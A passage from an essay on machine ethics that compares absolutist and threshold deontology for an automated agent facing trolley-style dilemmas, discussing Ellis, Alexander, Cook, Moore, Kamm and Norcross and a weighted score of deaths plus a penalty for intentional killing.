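Many people would think this result refutes the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the usual form of the objection, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill people unless someone tortures one innocent person. An absolutist must forbid the torture whether the device would kill ten people, a thousand or a million.

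### What an absolutist can reply

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist who follows him can agree that a million deaths would be a catastrophe and still deny that preventing it makes the killing right. But that reply only restates the position, and a better defence would explain why the number of deaths makes no difference.

One explanation starts from a right not to be used without consent. If nobody had been standing on the footbridge, the million would have died and could not have complained about Ian. The man's arrival doesn't give them a right to use his body to save themselves. If none of them has a claim to it, increasing their number doesn't create one.

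But this right covers every use of the man's body. If it has no exceptions, Ian may not pull out one of the man's hairs without permission, even to save the million. Hardly anyone would accept that. So an absolutist about killing has to explain why the right has exceptions when the man would lose a hair but none when he would lose his life.

An absolutist might instead deny that deaths add up, as Taurek did, because no one person suffers a million deaths. Anyone who accepts the three-rank rule can't consistently use this defence, because its last rank depends on adding up lives, as when Hank throws the switch.

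Two philosophers declined to answer the question. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider killing someone to avert disaster. Bernard Williams thought such situations were "beyond morality", so that people simply act, and he expected them to kill. A programmer can't use either response. A machine that never considers shoving someone will let the many die, just as an absolutist would, and "simply act" doesn't specify what the machine should do.

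### Where the ban gives way

Most philosophers who want to keep the ban on intentional killing but avoid the catastrophe choose threshold deontology. On this view, an act such as killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but it becomes permissible, and perhaps required, once enough is at stake. Thomas Nagel once suggested fifty lives as the threshold for murder. Some versions set the same threshold for every wrong, while others set a higher one for more serious wrongs, so that it takes less to justify a lie than a murder.

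The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the view, compares the threshold to a dam. Water rising behind a dam has no effect until it spills over the top.

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, attacked Moore's view, mainly because nothing seems to determine how many lives must be at stake before killing is permissible. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, had already made a similar objection. In Ellis's example, terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the acts must stop being wrong somewhere in between. But the wrongness of murder is supposed to be independent of its results, while the case for committing one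 depends entirely on results. Ellis argues that the two have no common scale, so nothing could make 49 lives too few and 50 enough.

Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on the more basic question of how stringent obligations are. If the duty not to lie is weaker than the duty not to kill, duties already differ in strength, and a threshold is just the point at which the opposing reasons match a duty's strength. This makes thresholds seem less ad hoc, but it doesn't settle how many deaths would justify a killing.

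Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, replaces the single threshold with a range. Researchers would set both ends by asking people in a community and averaging their judgments. If the range ran from 50 to 100 lives saved, murder would be forbidden below 50, optional within the range and required above 100. Alexander had said that even if nearly everyone's intuition settled on 56, he would want to know why that should decide the matter. Cook answers that threshold deontology only aims to systematize common-sense judgments, so it needs no deeper explanation.

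The poll is less democratic than it sounds, because Cook sets aside the answers of absolutists and of people who judge only by consequences. In the war dilemma that Guzmán and colleagues used, almost a third of the sample either always refused to bomb civilians or always chose the maximum. The range also gives a machine two arbitrary thresholds instead of one, and the machine still has to choose what to do in cases that fall between them.

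Still, the lack of a special reason for choosing 50 doesn't show that five lives and a million should get the same answer. Some men are bald, even though no exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald. If there is a best figure, a designer who sets no threshold gets every case above it wrong. A designer who picks 50 when the best figure is 80 is wrong only about the cases between 50 and 80.

### Writing a threshold into the rule

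Let *N* be the number of deaths under an option, and let *K* be 1 if the agent kills intentionally. To add a threshold of 50, a programmer can have an option with an intentional killing beat one without only if it leads to more than 50 fewer deaths. Options with the same *K* are still ranked by deaths. This gives the same ranking as a single score:

`score = N + 50 × K`

Ian chooses the option with the lowest score. With a million people on the track, watching scores 1,000,000 and shoving scores 1 + 50 = 51, so he shoves. With 51 people the scores are equal, and with fewer he watches. In the weak-constraint program, this change replaces `[1@2]` in the line about intentional killing with `[50@1]`. The solver then adds the penalty to the number of deaths instead of comparing intentional killings first.

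The result is no longer a lexical order, because a large enough difference in *N* now overrides a difference in *K*. A programmer could nominally keep three ranks by setting *K* to 0 for any killing that saves enough people, but *K* would then depend on the count of lives it is supposed to outrank.

Threshold deontology of this kind is therefore very close to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. The encyclopedia mentions an argument, which it traces to Amartya Sen, that the two views recommend the same acts if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Saul Smilansky says that such a mixture shouldn't be called deontology. Cook replies that a theory in which one murder weighs as much as fifty deaths is hardly an even mixture. The name matters little to a designer, who has to choose how many deaths equal one murder either way.

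In a different design, the machine ignores the ban and minimizes deaths if doing nothing would lead to at least 50 deaths, the threshold. The table compares the designs when 60 people are on the track.

| Ian's options | Three-rank rule | Penalty of 50 | Emergency switch at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, or shove the man | watch | shove | shove |
| Watch, shove the man, or turn the trolley toward five others | turn | turn | shove |

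In the lower row, turning the trolley kills five people as a side effect and shoving kills one intentionally. Under the emergency switch, Ian would use the man's body to save only four more people, because 60 were in danger to begin with. The penalty avoids this because an intentional killing has to save enough more people than any alternative would.

### One life short of the threshold

Alexander also objects that thresholds give strange results when the number of people at risk is close to the threshold. In his cases, police may torture an innocent person only to save at least 100 lives.

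Suppose torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 people. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in several places, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him talk. Once he reveals where one hostage is, only 99 are still in danger, so the police have to stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was meant to forbid. Cook thinks they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish. But he accepts that if the terrorist stops talking after revealing where fifty hostages are, the torture was never permissible. The police could then be acting wrongly for hours without any way of knowing it.

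In another case there are only 99 hostages, and the police know roughly where they are. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number to 100. They are then permitted to torture the mother, and everyone survives. The man may even be better off, because the explosion could have injured him where he was before. Cook objects that the police used him as a means to the torture.

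The score gives a simpler answer if the machine compares whole plans from the start. Suppose 50 people are on the track. Watching scores 50 and shoving scores 51. Luring two more people onto the track and then shoving also scores 51, which is still worse than watching. Luring them makes shoving the better option only if the machine scores its options again afterwards, when watching has risen to 52. A designer can prevent this by not counting anyone the machine has put in danger.

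Alexander's third case has 100 hostages again, but the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. The threshold allows them to torture one person, not two. Alexander asks whether they have wronged both siblings or only one, and if only one, which. A similar problem arises if it takes two men to stop a trolley that is heading for 60 people. If *K* is a yes-or-no test, shoving both scores 2 + 50 = 52, and Ian shoves them. If there is a penalty for each victim, it scores 102, and he doesn't. Counting each victim is surely better, since otherwise the second man's death would add only 1 to the score. It also lets us condemn the plan as a whole without saying which of the two men Ian would wrong.

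### Killing one person to stop five murders

In the cases so far, the deaths weighed against the killing have been accidental. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2021) describes a case in which five people are each about to murder a different victim. Another person, the protagonist, can prevent these murders only by committing one himself, killing a sixth person as a means.

The three-rank rule forbids the killing because *K* records only what the agent does. A designer who thinks intentional killing is especially bad might want *K* to record everyone's killings, and the rule would then no longer forbid this one.

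| What the second rank counts | If he does nothing | If he kills one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent kills intentionally | 0 | 1 | do nothing |
| Whether anyone does | 1 | 1 | kill, since fewer die |
| How many such killings there are | 5 | 1 | kill |

If the test were whether anyone kills, the ban on killing would be nearly useless. A single murder elsewhere that the agent can't prevent would give every option a 1, so the number of lives saved would decide the ranking.

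Counting all the killings avoids that problem but gives an odd result in the footbridge case. Ian must let the five die if the trolley's brakes have failed, but must push the man if a murderer sent the trolley toward them, because one intentional killing is better than five. The five are in the same danger in both cases, and the man on the bridge has done nothing wrong in either. McMahan, who would rather save 101 people from accidents than 100 from murder, would reject this result too.

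In 1974, Robert Nozick called the idea of minimizing rights violations, whoever commits them, a "utilitarianism of rights". He proposed instead that rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. He left open whether these constraints still hold in a catastrophe.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994), first published in 1982, Samuel Scheffler accepted that people may give extra weight to their own projects. But he found no good rationale for forbidding them to commit a wrong such as murder when doing so would prevent more wrongs of the same kind. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology: if murder is so terrible, why may nobody commit one to prevent five?

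The most common reply is that some duties belong to particular people. Parents have to look after their own children, and a father who neglects his daughter can't excuse himself by saying that he persuaded two other fathers to look after theirs. Similarly, the duty not to murder requires each person not to commit murder, but doesn't require anyone to keep the total number of murders low. Critics find this self-absorbed, because the agent seems to care more about avoiding guilt than about saving five lives.

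Frances Kamm's answer focuses on the victim rather than the agent. If morality allowed the protagonist to kill one person to stop five murders, everybody would have a lower status, including the five, because anyone could permissibly be used this way. The ban expresses how inviolable people are, even when others violate it. But if the six potential victims didn't know who would be the one and who would be among the five, allowing the killing would raise each person's chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6. Kamm has to hold that being inviolable can matter more than this better chance of survival.

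A machine has a practical reason to count only its own killings. In a simpler version of Ellis's example, terrorists threaten to murder one hostage unless someone else commits a murder. If the machine minimized everyone's intentional killings, a criminal with two hostages could make it kill a person of his choice. With a penalty of 50, the criminal would need at least 52. A higher penalty raises the number of hostages needed for this kind of blackmail, which is a reason to set it high.

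Even "its own killings" can mean two things. Suppose a machine has wrongly launched five armed drones at five people and can recall them only by killing a sixth. If *K* covers everything the machine has done or will do, killing the sixth person reduces its total from five to one. If *K* covers only the choice it faces now, the machine must let the drones strike. Nozick's constraints follow the second reading. The parent analogy doesn't settle this case, because the machine would be the killer whichever option it chose.

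### A million people blinded

Suppose a machine can save one man from a trolley only by setting off a flash that permanently blinds a million people. If it does, nobody dies, so the first rank requires the flash and the lower ranks don't affect the choice. Even if the second rank did apply, it wouldn't rule out blinding people on purpose, because *K* counts only killings.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues against this kind of priority. His main target is the claim that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. The argument compares a series of harms, each a little less serious than the one before:

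1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
2. That many mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
3. The series continues through broken ankles and mild sprains until it reaches mild headaches.
4. If each stage is less bad than the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches.

Norcross concludes that a consequentialist must allow killing an innocent person to prevent enough headaches. He accepts that a deontologist could agree about which outcome is worse and still forbid the killing. That reply defends the second rank, no intentional killing, but not the first, no death, which applies to outcomes whether or not anyone kills.

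The three-rank rule rejects the series at step 1. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The first rank implies that it is, and I doubt many designers who chose it had this case in mind.

<br>
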